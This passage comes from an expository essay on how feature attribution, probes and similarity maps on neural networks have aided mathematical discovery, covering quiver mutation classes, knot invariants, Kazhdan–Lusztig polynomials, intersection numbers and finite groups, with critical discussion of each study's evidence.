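It is hard to say how much time the network saved. The team had generated every type D̃ quiver with 7 to 11 vertices, so they could have drawn the unexplained ones and sorted them by hand. A mathematician might well try counting cycles first. But the list is long and the same quiver can look very different in two drawings, so a rough division into two clusters is a real help. A fair test would compare mathematicians sorting the same list with and without the clusters.

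In the first version of the paper, from 12 November 2024, He and colleagues called type D̃ a "previously unknown" case and presented their theorem as new mathematics. They then learned of Henrich's theorem, which had appeared as a preprint in 2009 and in a journal in 2011, and which covers type D̃ along with types A, B, D and two other extended types. The published version of July 2025 has a footnote about Henrich's theorem, and in the abstract He and colleagues now claim to "independently discover" the criteria. In a summary for general readers, they describe the work as recovering one theorem and independently recovering another result.

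Differences of language may have made the earlier theorem easy to miss. Henrich writes of "diagrams" instead of quivers, uses the symbol $\mathbb{D}^{(1)}$ for type D̃, and defines the families as pieces of certain infinite graphs. The content is similar, though. Most of Henrich's type D̃ diagrams consist of two type D patterns connected through a type A part. When the patterns are close enough together, mutation can make them join and then merge, producing further families. One family has two cycles that share a vertex, and another has a single cycle with a smaller pattern built into it. A description by separate pairs of patterns would leave these kinds of quiver unexplained.

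Mathematicians in this area often rediscover results even without neural networks. Henrich notes that the results for type D overlap with those Vatne had obtained independently. Buan and Vatne acknowledge that two earlier papers already contained the type A class, one implicitly and the other in a different formulation.

The missed reference means that He and colleagues cannot claim a new result, but it makes the case a more useful test of the method. They knew the four subtypes of type D before they looked at the activations, and that knowledge could have influenced what they saw. But they had no list of families in mind when they examined the type D̃ clusters, and Henrich's theorem later confirmed their answer, which is about as close to a blind test as this kind of research usually comes.

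### What the researchers supplied

Even for type D̃, He and colleagues expected the answer to be a list of patterns, and they chose a network and an attribution method that would bring out patterns. They explain that they picked an architecture suited to recognising subgraphs because earlier characterisations of mutation classes had relied on particular subgraphs. Highlighted arrows would have been much less help if the classes had differed in some global quantity, such as a determinant.

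They also chose the classes, which affects what the network has to learn. A classifier only needs features that separate the classes it is shown. With types A, E and the extended types as alternatives, a partial description of type D can be enough for high accuracy, but the theorem has to exclude every other quiver. The mathematicians had to turn patterns that distinguish type D from five other types into conditions that hold for type D and no other quiver.

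Earlier machine-learning studies of quiver mutation, by Bao and colleagues and by Dechant and colleagues, had measured how well networks performed but had not tried to explain the networks. The study by He and colleagues added the explanation and the proof. Their network produced scores and vectors, and a person guided the analysis at each stage by choosing the subtypes for the linear classifier, the quivers to leave out before clustering, the value of $k$, and the words "one cycle" and "two cycles".

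### A smaller repetition of the task

The quiver tutorial in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, which the physicist Yidi Qi gave at a workshop in Banff in April 2026, repeats the classification at a scale small enough for a laptop. It keeps the design of four layers with 32 numbers per vertex, for a total of 17,696 parameters, but uses only types A and D. After eleven passes through the 800 training quivers, the network classified all of them correctly. It also classified 99 of the 100 larger test quivers correctly.

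This result supports, with far less data, the finding that such a network can apply what it has learned to slightly larger quivers, though the task is easier because there are two classes instead of six. The test set is small, so one error in 100 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. Qi attributes the transfer to the network's use of neighbourhoods, which look much the same in quivers with 8 and 9 vertices. Qi also asks whether four layers become too few as quivers grow. The fall in accuracy to 89.1% at 20 vertices that He and colleagues measured suggests that the network does get worse on larger quivers, though depth may not be the cause.

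The tutorial repeats only the training. Qi did not compute attributions for the quivers, look for Vatne's subtypes in the hidden layers or compare the network with an untrained one, but names explainability methods as an obvious next test. The comparison with an untrained network would take little compute, because the network has only 17,696 parameters and trains in minutes. It would involve fitting the same linear classifier for the four subtypes to the network before and after training, and comparing the two accuracies.

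## What has feature attribution contributed to new theorems?

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Davies and colleagues used feature attribution to find two new theorems, one about knots and one about permutations. The paper also introduced the workflow that He and colleagues followed three years later with their quiver network, though the theorems they reached were already in the literature.

### Two kinds of knot invariant

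A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are equivalent if one can be moved and stretched into the other without being cut. To tell knots apart, topologists compute invariants, quantities that are equal for equivalent knots. Some invariants are algebraic and others geometric, and the two kinds come from quite different parts of mathematics.

The signature, written $\sigma(K)$, is an algebraic invariant. To compute it, a topologist builds a surface whose edge is the knot, records in a matrix how loops on the surface link with one another, and adds the matrix to its transpose. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For the trefoil, the simplest real knot, the sum can be

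$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The signature of a knot is always an even number.

The space around most knots has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature, called hyperbolic geometry, and the geometric invariants are measurements made in it, such as volume. Close to the knot, this space narrows into an endless tube called a cusp, whose cross-section is a flat torus. On this torus, the meridian is a loop that goes once around the strand, and the longitude is a loop that runs once along the whole knot. When the torus is unrolled onto a plane, each loop becomes a straight displacement that can be written as a complex number, $\mu$ for the meridian and $\lambda$ for the longitude. The plane can be rotated to make $\lambda$ real, which leaves three measurements of the cusp: $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary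 parts of $\mu$.

Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements, and it was right for 78% of the knots in a held-out test set, against a baseline of 25%. Every wrong answer was off by 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even. The three cusp measurements had the highest gradient saliency scores. The team retrained the network ten times, with new starting weights and new divisions of the data, to see how much the scores varied.

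### The natural slope

With only three quantities to think about, the mathematicians found a combination of them that has a geometric meaning. They called it the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

If you walk across the torus from a point on the meridian, at right angles to it, until you meet the meridian again, your displacement is one longitude minus some number $s$ of meridians, or $\lambda - s\mu$. This is perpendicular to $\mu$ exactly when $\lambda/\mu - s$ has no real part, so the slope $s$ is the real part of $\lambda/\mu$. For the made-up values $\lambda = 8$ and $\mu = 1 + i$, the slope is 4 and the displacement is $4 - 4i$, which is perpendicular to $1 + i$.

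A plot of signature against slope showed a clear linear trend, with the signature close to half the slope. A linear model that used only the slope reached 78% accuracy, the same as the network with all its inputs. The accuracies therefore give no evidence that the network had learned anything about the signature beyond its relation to the slope.

The saliency scores could not have supplied the formula. If $\mu = a + bi$ and $\lambda$ is real, then

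$$\text{slope} = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2},$$

but many other functions of $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ would give the same three inputs high scores. The gradient at a single knot can even suggest that an essential quantity is irrelevant. The derivative of the slope with respect to $a$ is $\lambda(b^2 - a^2)/(a^2+b^2)^2$, which is zero in the example above because $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Yet the slope itself would fall from 4 to 0 if $a$ were 0. Averaging over many knots removes accidents of this kind, but it still produces only a ranking of the inputs.

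### The conjecture that failed

The first conjecture of Davies and colleagues was that constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ exist such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where vol is the hyperbolic volume. The gap between twice the signature and the slope could then grow no faster than the volume. Several large datasets agreed with this.

The team then tried to disprove the conjecture using very unusual knots. They made the knots from braids of four, five or six strands in which two neighbouring strands cross each other three to ten times in a row and the whole pattern may repeat up to ten times. They found counterexamples among these 35,870 knots.

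The repair came from further down the saliency ranking, where one of the next most influential measurements was the injectivity radius. This is roughly half the length of the shortest closed geodesic, a loop that is as straight as the geometry allows. With it, the team proved that some constant $c$ satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

for every hyperbolic knot. The last factor is 1 when the injectivity radius is 1, 8 when it is 0.5, and 1,000 when it is 0.1, so the inequality allows a much larger gap for knots with very short geodesics. The radius tends not to get very small in practice, even for knots of large volume. The team also proved a version that replaces this factor with information about the short geodesics themselves.

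For ordinary knots, the theorem is much weaker than the pattern that led to it. To fit the data, $c$ must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3. Even with $c = 0.3$, the theorem would allow a knot with volume 20 and injectivity radius 0.5 to have a signature up to 24 away from half its slope, whereas the network's predictions were never off by more than 2 on its test knots. But the theorem holds for all hyperbolic knots and has consequences in topology. For example, it means that the natural slope constrains the genus, or number of holes, of surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their boundary.

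### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

Nine days after the *Nature* paper appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a critical review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two: the 78% accuracy, which indicated that a relation existed, and the analysis that reduced the inputs to three. People did the rest, with the help of specialised knot software that was probably more sophisticated than the network. Davis argues that deep learning works best when there are many low-level inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer depends on them in an immensely complex way. The knot problem had nearly three million examples but only about twelve inputs, and the answer depended on three of them through a simple formula. He therefore thinks a network with 200,000 parameters was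 an odd choice and that conventional statistics or a support vector machine (an older, simpler kind of classifier) would have been more suitable.

A linear model on the slope equals the network, which is evidence for Davis because it shows how simple the relation is. But the slope was not among the original inputs, and a linear regression on the raw measurements, the most conventional method, would probably have missed $b$ and $\lambda$, two of the three inputs that mattered. This is because a knot and its mirror image have the same $b$ and $\lambda$, but opposite signs of $a$, the slope and the signature.

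| $a$ | $b$ | $\lambda$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 2 | 8 | −1.6 |

The average slope is 0 whether $b$ is 1 or 2. In a dataset with equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed knots, a linear regression would therefore give both $b$ and $\lambda$ coefficients of about zero and pick out only $a$. A method that allows for interactions between the inputs, such as a support vector machine or a set of decision trees, could have found all three.

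So Davis is probably right about the more flexible of the older methods, although neither Davis nor Davies and colleagues report trying one on the original measurements. The network did need little effort or computing power. Davies and colleagues started with reasonable settings and never had to tune them, and they could train each model on a single graphics processor within several hours. The knot theorem shows that attribution on a network can be enough to find a new relation, but it doesn't show that a network was necessary to find this one.

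Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition", arguing that people grasp a mathematical idea intuitively by connecting it to something familiar, like space or motion. The network showed only that a pattern held most of the time and depended mainly on certain features. That helps mathematicians choose which conjectures to pursue, but their understanding of the slope came from their own picture of a walk across a torus.

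### An approximate formula for the volume

Craven, Jejjala and Kar had already used a similar approach with a different attribution method in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* (2021). They wanted to estimate a knot's hyperbolic volume from its Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians had reason to expect some link because the volume conjecture proposes that the long-run behaviour of an infinite family of related polynomials, the coloured Jones polynomials, encodes the volume. The conjecture does not provide a formula that uses the ordinary Jones polynomial alone.

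The three researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. Unlike gradient saliency, this method divides up the output itself. It starts at the last layer and passes the output value back through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The shares that arrive at the inputs are the scores. When the inputs were values of the Jones polynomial $J$ at different points on the unit circle in the complex plane, a few of these points received most of the relevance. The researchers then fitted a formula that needs only one of them:

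$$\text{vol}(K) \approx 6.20\,\log\big(|J(e^{3\pi i/4})| + 6.77\big) - 0.94$$

Its average error is 2.86% on the 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, about the same as the network's.

This formula approximates the volume of typical knots in the census, but it cannot be proved for all knots as it stands. Since the absolute value is never negative, the formula cannot give a volume below about 10.9. The figure-eight knot has a volume of about 2.03, but the formula gives 12.8. Errors like this hardly affect the average error, because about four-fifths of the knots in the census have 16 crossings and small knots are very rare. As with the slope, the attribution method selected the input, and people chose the logarithm and fitted the constants.

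### Permutations and their polynomials

The second project of Davies and colleagues concerned Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which govern the structure of the basic building blocks of symmetry in several important cases. Each suitable pair of permutations has one such polynomial. The input was a large graph instead of a short list of measurements.

A permutation can be written as a list, such as 021. An inversion is a pair of entries in the wrong order, and a reflection is a swap of two entries. An arrow goes from one permutation to another if a reflection turns the first into the second and increases the number of inversions. The Bruhat interval between two permutations consists of every permutation on a path of arrows from the lower one to the upper one, and all the arrows between these permutations. The interval from 012 to 210 contains all six permutations of three entries, joined by nine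 arrows.

The polynomial for that pair is 1. Davies and colleagues write that other polynomials first appear with five entries, but Zeng and colleagues give an example with four, the pair 1234 and 3412, whose polynomial is $1 + q$. Intervals become very large as the number of entries grows. With nine entries, the largest has 362,880 permutations, too many for anyone to develop much intuition about its graph.

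The usual algorithms for computing the polynomial require labels giving the permutation at each vertex and the reflection for each arrow. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured that the labels are unnecessary because two intervals of the same shape always have the same polynomial, even if they consist of different permutations. This combinatorial invariance conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, a broad family of groups generated by reflections. The best-known Coxeter groups are the symmetric groups, which are the groups of permutations.

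### What the salient vertices had in common

Davies and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled interval. The data contained 24,322 intervals from the permutations of nine entries. Among graphs of the same size, the team kept only one interval for each distinct polynomial, because simple polynomials would otherwise have dominated the data. The network passed information along the arrows four times and treated each coefficient as a separate classification problem. Davis reports that its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient.

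The team then tried other ways of presenting the interval. One, inspired by earlier work of Braden and MacPherson, was to keep only part of the graph. This raised the accuracies to between 95.6% and 99%, which was strong evidence that the smaller graph contained most of what the polynomial depends on. But the idea came from existing mathematics, and the network's role was to show that this choice worked better than others. Davis would like to know how many choices the team tried, since that would show how much useless work the network saved them.

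Saliency came in at the next step. For each interval $G$, the team computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of each vertex $v$, and kept the vertices where it was largest:

$$S_G = \left\{ v \in G : \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v} \right| > C_k \right\}$$

The team set the threshold $C_k$ at the 99th percentile of the gradient values, which kept only about one vertex in a hundred. A list of vertices from a graph with thousands of them is uninformative by itself, so they restored the labels, which the network had never received, and counted how often each reflection appeared on the arrows between the remaining vertices.

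If the entries run from 0 to $N-1$, a reflection is extremal when it moves the smallest or largest entry, and simple when it swaps two consecutive numbers, such as 3 and 4. For the more complicated coefficients, those of $q^3$ and $q^4$, extremal reflections were more common among the salient vertices than in the whole dataset, and simple reflections were less common. The definition of the polynomials gives some reason to expect simple reflections to behave differently, but the team had not expected extremal reflections to stand out.

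They checked the pattern by retraining the model ten times and comparing the results with ten random samples of the same size from the dataset. The difference was highly significant for extremal reflections ($P = 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$) and even more so for simple ones, and it persisted when they moved the threshold anywhere between the 95th and the 99.5th percentile. This rules out a fluke of one training run, but the shape of the graph alone could still produce the pattern, because they compared the results with average arrows and not with the saliency of an untrained network (a later section covers that check). This didn't affect the mathematics, since the team only needed a clue to something they could prove.

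### The hypercube decomposition

The clue led them to ask what extremal reflections do to an interval. The permutations in the interval that have the entry 0 in the same position as the lowest permutation form a smaller Bruhat interval once the 0 is deleted. Every arrow that leaves this set has to move the 0, so it is an extremal reflection.

In the interval from 012 to 210, the permutations 012 and 021 both have 0 in first place. Deleting the 0 leaves 12 and 21, which form the complete interval for two entries. Four arrows lead from these two permutations to the rest of the interval. Two go from 012 to 102 and 210, and two go from 021 to 120 and 201. All four swap 0 with another entry.

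In general, the outgoing arrows form hypercubes, the equivalents of a square or a cube in any number of dimensions. An interval thus consists of a smaller interval, whose polynomials one can assume are known, and a hypercube structure that connects it to the rest. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, proved a new formula for computing the polynomial from these two components.

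The formula does not prove the invariance conjecture, because finding the right decomposition requires knowing which arrows are extremal, and that information is in the labels. However, many intervals can be split into a smaller part and hypercubes in several ways, and a computer can search for such splits in the unlabeled graph. The team tested the formula on these other decompositions, and it worked in every case, for all of the roughly three million intervals with up to seven entries and for more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes with eight or nine. They conjectured that any hypercube decomposition gives the correct polynomial. If so, the labels are unnecessary, and combinatorial invariance follows for symmetric groups.

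Davis accepts that the objection to the knot result does not apply here, because the inputs were enormous, the relation was complicated, and the network provided information that the mathematicians had not anticipated. He adds that they needed deep knowledge of the problem at almost every stage, including the design of the network, which imitated the known algorithms for labelled intervals. This example supports feature attribution more strongly than the knot result does, because it is hard to see how anyone would have noticed the excess of extremal reflections without a trained model.

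### What became of the invariance conjecture

Other mathematicians continued the work on hypercubes. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, proved the hypercube conjecture for intervals that start at the identity, the permutation with no inversions. (BBDVW are the initials of Blundell and the four co-authors.) Combinatorial invariance was already known for these intervals, so the new result was the hypercube formula. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) describes how hypercubes also led to a proof of invariance for a larger class, the elementary intervals. The paper itself proves that a related conjecture, which would also imply invariance for symmetric groups, holds for every interval that has only the standard decompositions.

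Progress also came from methods that did not use the network. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, proved that the shape of the interval determines the coefficient of $q$ in every Coxeter group. They also proved the full conjecture for intervals of length at most 6, where the length is the difference in inversions between the top and the bottom. Esposito, Marietti and Stella (2025), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups*, divided the paths through an interval into families called flipclasses, which can be studied separately. By September 2026, this approach had settled the conjecture for all intervals of length up to 12 in symmetric groups, and PatternMiner, the automated system of Zeng and colleagues, had narrowed the possible form of a counterexample of length 13.

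An internal OpenAI model then wrote a proposed proof of the whole conjecture, in a manuscript dated 24 September 2026. OpenAI published it on 6 October in a collection of 722 papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts are at different stages of verification, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. Zeng and colleagues treat the conjecture as resolved, but Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, write only that the manuscript "claims to prove" it. If the proof is correct, Lusztig and Dyer were right that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval.

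Neither group's description of this proof connects it with hypercubes, so it would be wrong to count it as a success for saliency. Invariance by itself would not settle the hypercube conjecture either. Invariance means that intervals of the same shape share a polynomial, whereas the hypercube conjecture gives a way to compute that polynomial from any decomposition of the graph. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini point out that the stronger conjecture about flipclasses also remains open.

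Practical methods of computing the polynomial without labels are still in demand. Caselli and Marietti (2026) report in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* that they had nearly finished one when OpenAI's manuscript appeared. Their algorithm covers a family of intervals, including every interval whose lowest permutation has at most one inversion. It pairs up the permutations in an interval according to certain rules and, where no complete pairing exists, builds a larger interval that has one. They developed the mathematics without AI and consider it valuable regardless of what happens to OpenAI's proof.

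## What have probes and similarity maps found in hidden states?

Davies and colleagues found their theorems by identifying which inputs affected a network's output. A study by He and colleagues also examined the hidden vectors, using PCA, a linear probe and k-means. Three other projects have searched hidden vectors for known mathematics, in networks that compute intersection numbers, multiply in finite groups and classify quaternion algebras. The intersection-number project reported finding everything it looked for, though its evidence is not the strongest of the three. The finite-group project found some of what it looked for, and the quaternion-algebra project found nothing.

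### Intersection numbers

Enumerative geometry counts the objects that meet a set of geometric conditions. For example, exactly one conic passes through five points in general position. Hashemi, Corominas and Giacchetto (2024), in *Can Transformers Do Enumerative Geometry?*, trained a network to compute intersection numbers, which are counts of this kind for curves. A curve here is a surface with $g$ holes (its genus) and $n$ marked points. All such curves together form a space of $3g-3+n$ complex dimensions, called a moduli space, and each marked point supplies a condition that lowers the dimension by one. Suppose a mathematician imposes the first point's condition $d_1$ times, the second point's $d_2$ times and so on, with

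$$d_1 + \dots + d_n = 3g - 3 + n.$$

Then only isolated curves remain, and the intersection number $\langle d_1, \dots, d_n\rangle_g$ counts them. A curve with symmetries counts as a fraction, so the total is often not a whole number. The simplest intersection number in genus 1 is $\langle 1\rangle_1 = 1/24$.

Mathematicians can compute these numbers from a set of recursive rules, the Virasoro constraints, but the amount of computation grows like $g! \cdot 2^n$. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its inputs are $g$, $n$, the list $d$ and a table $B$ of some of the recursion's coefficients. Hashemi and colleagues trained it on numbers up to genus 13 and measured its accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average of the true values. $R^2$ was 0.996 at genus 14 and 0.938 at genus 17.

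### The dilaton equation

When a curve gains a marked point and the new entry in the list is a 1, the dilaton equation gives the new intersection number:

$$\langle 1, d_1, \dots, d_n\rangle_g = (2g-2+n)\,\langle d_1, \dots, d_n\rangle_g$$

Starting from $\langle 1\rangle_1 = 1/24$, it gives $\langle 1,1\rangle_1 = 1/24$ and then $\langle 1,1,1\rangle_1 = 1/12$.

To look for this equation in the network, Hashemi and colleagues recorded the hidden vector just before the final prediction stage for every intersection number of a given genus. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors and mapped the pairs that scored at least 0.98. On a second map, they marked the pairs that the dilaton equation links. They found that the highly similar pairs followed the equation, even for genera absent from training. They conclude that the network has learned the Virasoro constraints, which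 imply the dilaton equation. According to 2025 conference slides by Hashemi, Corominas and Giacchetto, the similarity map also narrowed a search for identities from about ten million candidates to about a thousand.

The comparison of the maps is visual, so it is hard to tell how many of the similar pairs obey the equation, or how many pairs that obey it fall below 0.98. A more basic problem is that dilaton pairs have nearly identical inputs. The entries must add up to $3g-3+n$, so if $n$ goes up by one while the genus and the other entries stay the same, the new entry must be 1. A map that measured only the overlap between lists of the same genus would pick out the same pairs, and an untrained network might produce such a map.

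Hashemi and colleagues write that the network had no prior exposure to the rules, but the table $B$ contains the dilaton equation in disguise. When one entry is 1, the recursion needs only coefficients from $B$, one for each remaining entry $d_i$, and each equals $(2d_i+1)/3$. Their sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2d_i+1}{3} = \frac{2(3g-3+n)+n}{3} = 2g-2+n,$$

which is the factor in the equation.

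The network's errors would be a better test of whether it applies the dilaton equation internally. Its predictions at genus 17 are imperfect, but if it applied the equation, its two predictions for a dilaton pair should still have the ratio $2g-2+n$ even when both are wrong.

### The search for 2/3

Hashemi and colleagues then looked for a constant. When the genus is large compared with the number of marked points, the intersection numbers follow a simple law:

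$$\langle d_1,\dots,d_n\rangle_g \prod_{i=1}^{n}(2d_i+1)!! \;\approx\; \frac{2^n}{4\pi}\,\frac{\Gamma(2g-2+n)}{(2/3)^{2g-2+n}}$$

Here $m!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $m$, and $\Gamma(m)$ is $(m-1)!$. Delecroix and colleagues conjectured this law and Aggarwal proved it. *Resurgent large genus asymptotics of intersection numbers* (Eynard, Garcia-Failde and colleagues, 2023) traces the 2/3 to the growth rate of the Airy function, a classical function from physics, and shows how to compute all the corrections to the law. With one marked point, the law overestimates the true value by 31% at genus 2 and by 3% at genus 15.

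A probe cannot decode 2/3 directly, because the constant is the same for every input. Hashemi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a candidate $A$ and trained a probe to predict the right-hand side,

$$T_A(g,n) = \frac{2^n}{4\pi}\,\frac{\Gamma(2g-2+n)}{A^{\,2g-2+n}},$$

from the hidden vectors. They repeated this for 90 candidate fractions and compared the scores, which they report as strong evidence for 2/3. They suggest that mathematicians could use the same search to guess a constant that nobody knows yet.

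The weakness of this test is that $T_A$ depends only on $g$, $n$ and the candidate. Both $g$ and $n$ are inputs, and the network mixes them into its hidden representation shortly before the stage that the team probed. The team's own PCA plots show the hidden vectors arranged by genus and by number of marked points. A flexible probe could therefore compute $T_A$ from $g$ and $n$ even if the network had no trace of the growth law. It could do so for wrong candidates too, since on a logarithmic scale the targets differ only by a multiple of $2g-2+n$:

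$$\log T_A = \log T_{2/3} + (2g-2+n)\,\log\frac{2/3}{A}$$

Some candidates may score worse than others because their targets are larger or more spread out, and so harder to fit.

The constant is also easy to estimate without a network. For one marked point, the intersection number is exactly $1/(24^g\, g!)$. If we put the values for genus 14 and genus 15 into the growth law and divide one equation by the other, the only unknown left is $A$, which comes out as 0.6659. Both this calculation and the probes assume that the law has the right form.

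The probes for the corrections have the same problem. A non-linear probe predicted the first few correction terms with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.63 for a linear probe, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the network represents these terms non-linearly. But Eynard and colleagues proved that each correction comes from a polynomial in $n$ and in the numbers of entries equal to 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first polynomial is quadratic in $n$ and the number of zeros. A hidden vector that recorded only those two counts would give a similar result, because only a non-linear probe can square them.

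Hashemi and colleagues report no probes trained on random labels, on an untrained network's activations or on the inputs alone. The inputs-only probe would be the most useful of these controls, because if a probe given only $g$, $n$ and $d$ also reached 0.98, the score would not be evidence that the network had computed the corrections.

They did, however, test the network by swapping inputs. In examples of genus 15, they replaced one input with the corresponding input from another example and left the rest alone. The list (29, 10, 5, 3, 1, 0), for instance, has six entries but might go in with $n = 3$. The slides give these results:

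| Swapped input | $R^2$ of the predicted numbers | $R^2$ of the probe for the growth law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| $n$ | −12.6 | 0.52 |
| $B$ | 0.54 | −2.77 |
| $d$ | −52.2 | 0.43 |

(Another version of the paper has slightly different figures, including 0.93 for the probe without a swap and −3.62 after swapping $B$, but the pattern is the same.)

The predictions clearly depend on $d$ and $n$, as they should, but the probe surprisingly tolerates a wrong $d$ better than a wrong $B$. Hashemi and colleagues infer a causal connection between $B$ and the growth constant. A simpler explanation is that the size of the table $B$ depends on $3g-3+n$, so when the genus is fixed at 15, $B$ reveals $n$, and $T_A$ varies only with $n$. Swapping $B$ may therefore have put the wrong $n$ into the part of the hidden vector the probe relied on. The swaps also create combinations that never occur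 in training, and a probe fitted to normal hidden vectors may fail on abnormal ones whatever they encode.

### Commutativity in small groups

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, chose much simpler mathematics and used more controls. They trained small networks to multiply in finite groups. A group is a set with an associative operation $\star$ that combines any two elements into a third. One element, the identity $e$, leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse. The team used three families:

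- **Cyclic groups** are addition on a clock face. In $C_{100}$, 70 + 45 = 15.
- **Symmetric groups** consist of permutations. $S_5$ has the 120 permutations of five objects.
- **Dihedral groups** consist of the symmetries of regular polygons. $D_{30}$ has 30 rotations and 30 reflections.

The networks were transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks like the hand-built example). Each network took two elements as input and predicted their product. In the reported runs, the training set contained 80% of all pairs. The labels contained nothing about commutativity, the identity or subgroups, and the team wanted to know whether these ideas could still be recovered.

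An operation is commutative if $g \star h = h \star g$ for all elements, which holds in cyclic groups but not in the others. Kvinge and colleagues measured symmetric consistency, the share of test pairs for which the network $f$ gives the same answer in both orders:

$$\frac{\#\{\,f(g,h) = f(h,g)\,\}}{\#\{\text{pairs tested}\}}$$

The two answers have to match, but they don't have to be right. On its own, a high score is weak evidence of commutativity, because a lookup table that is always right scores 1. The control is equal-value consistency, which compares the network's answers to sums that have the same value but different elements. For example, it compares 30 + 45 with 70 + 5, while the first score compares 30 + 45 with 45 + 30. The lookup table scores 1 on this measure too, so the evidence for commutativity is a period in training when the first score is higher than the second.

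Such a period occurred in the runs on $C_{100}$. At the start, both scores were high because the networks gave the same wrong answer to almost everything. Both then fell, but equal-value consistency fell much further, and symmetric consistency recovered sooner. Kvinge and colleagues also removed every training example that contained a chosen element. On pairs with that element, symmetric consistency fell and never recovered, though it stayed above the 1 in 100 expected from independent guesses.

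In transformers trained on $C_{100}$, the hidden vectors for $(g,h)$ and $(h,g)$ also had a higher cosine similarity than those for other pairs with equal sums. The shared answer therefore can't explain the difference, but the shared inputs could. The pairs (30, 45) and (45, 30) contain the same two elements, and Kvinge and colleagues point out that a transformer encodes an element in the same way in either position, apart from a marker for the position. The same test on a non-commutative group such as $S_5$, where swapping two permutations usually changes the product, would help separate the explanations. If the hidden vectors for the two orders were just as similar there, the similarity would reflect the architecture and not commutativity. The team reports the similarity test only for cyclic groups. They call each piece of evidence fairly weak on its own and conclude that the networks learn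 some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

### The identity that nobody could find

The search for a special rule for the identity element $e$ failed. If a network had such a rule, its accuracy on products such as $g \star e$ should at some point have risen ahead of its overall accuracy, but the two rose together in every experiment. No network could reliably answer $g \star e = g$ for an element $g$ missing from training.

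The second of these tests may be almost impossible to pass. Every element has its own input unit or token, so an element that never appears in training keeps essentially random weights. To answer $g \star e = g$, the network must connect the input for $g$ with the output for $g$, and training does not make that connection unless the design uses the same code for inputs and outputs. The corresponding test for commutativity is easier, because the network only has to give the same answer for $a \star b$ and $b \star a$, even if that answer is wrong.

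The first test is fairer but not very sensitive. Only 199 of the 10,000 products in $C_{100}$ involve the identity, and a 20% test set would contain about 40 of them. Kvinge and colleagues also had no test for the identity in the hidden vectors, because they could not work out what it should look like there. They leave open whether the networks never learned the concept or the tests missed it.

### Subgroups and random subsets

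A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the even numbers in $C_{100}$. Kvinge and colleagues labelled each pair $(g,h)$ by whether both elements belonged to a chosen subgroup, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the hidden vectors. Their subgroups included those with 50 and 20 elements in $C_{100}$, the rotations in $D_{30}$ and $D_{50}$, and the alternating subgroup of $S_5$, which contains the 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps.

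A probe might succeed only because the hidden vector still records which two elements went in. In that case, it could memorize any set of elements, subgroup or not. So Kvinge and colleagues also trained probes on random sets of the same size, which have no algebraic structure. These sets have the same baseline accuracy as the subgroup. Both permutations are even in only a quarter of the pairs from $S_5$, so a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, both for the subgroup of even permutations and for a random set of 60 elements.

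The probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers. The test is uninformative in the early layers of a perceptron, because the input has a separate unit for each element and a linear probe can pick out any set. The final layers must encode the product, but a probe using only the product could not exceed 75% accuracy, because an even product is as likely to come from two odd permutations as from two even ones. The success on $S_5$ therefore suggests that the later layers retain some information about whether each permutation is even or odd.

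This did not happen in every run. Some networks multiplied very accurately while probes on them did little better than guessing. In $S_5$, probes detected the alternating subgroup in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the training data to converge, but not in those that took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower training leads to cleaner solutions with more algebraic structure. They plotted only three transformers for $S_5$, and these differed too much for a useful average, so the link with training time is an observed trend, not an established effect. Still, a failed probe on one trained network is weak evidence about another, even one with the same architecture and data.

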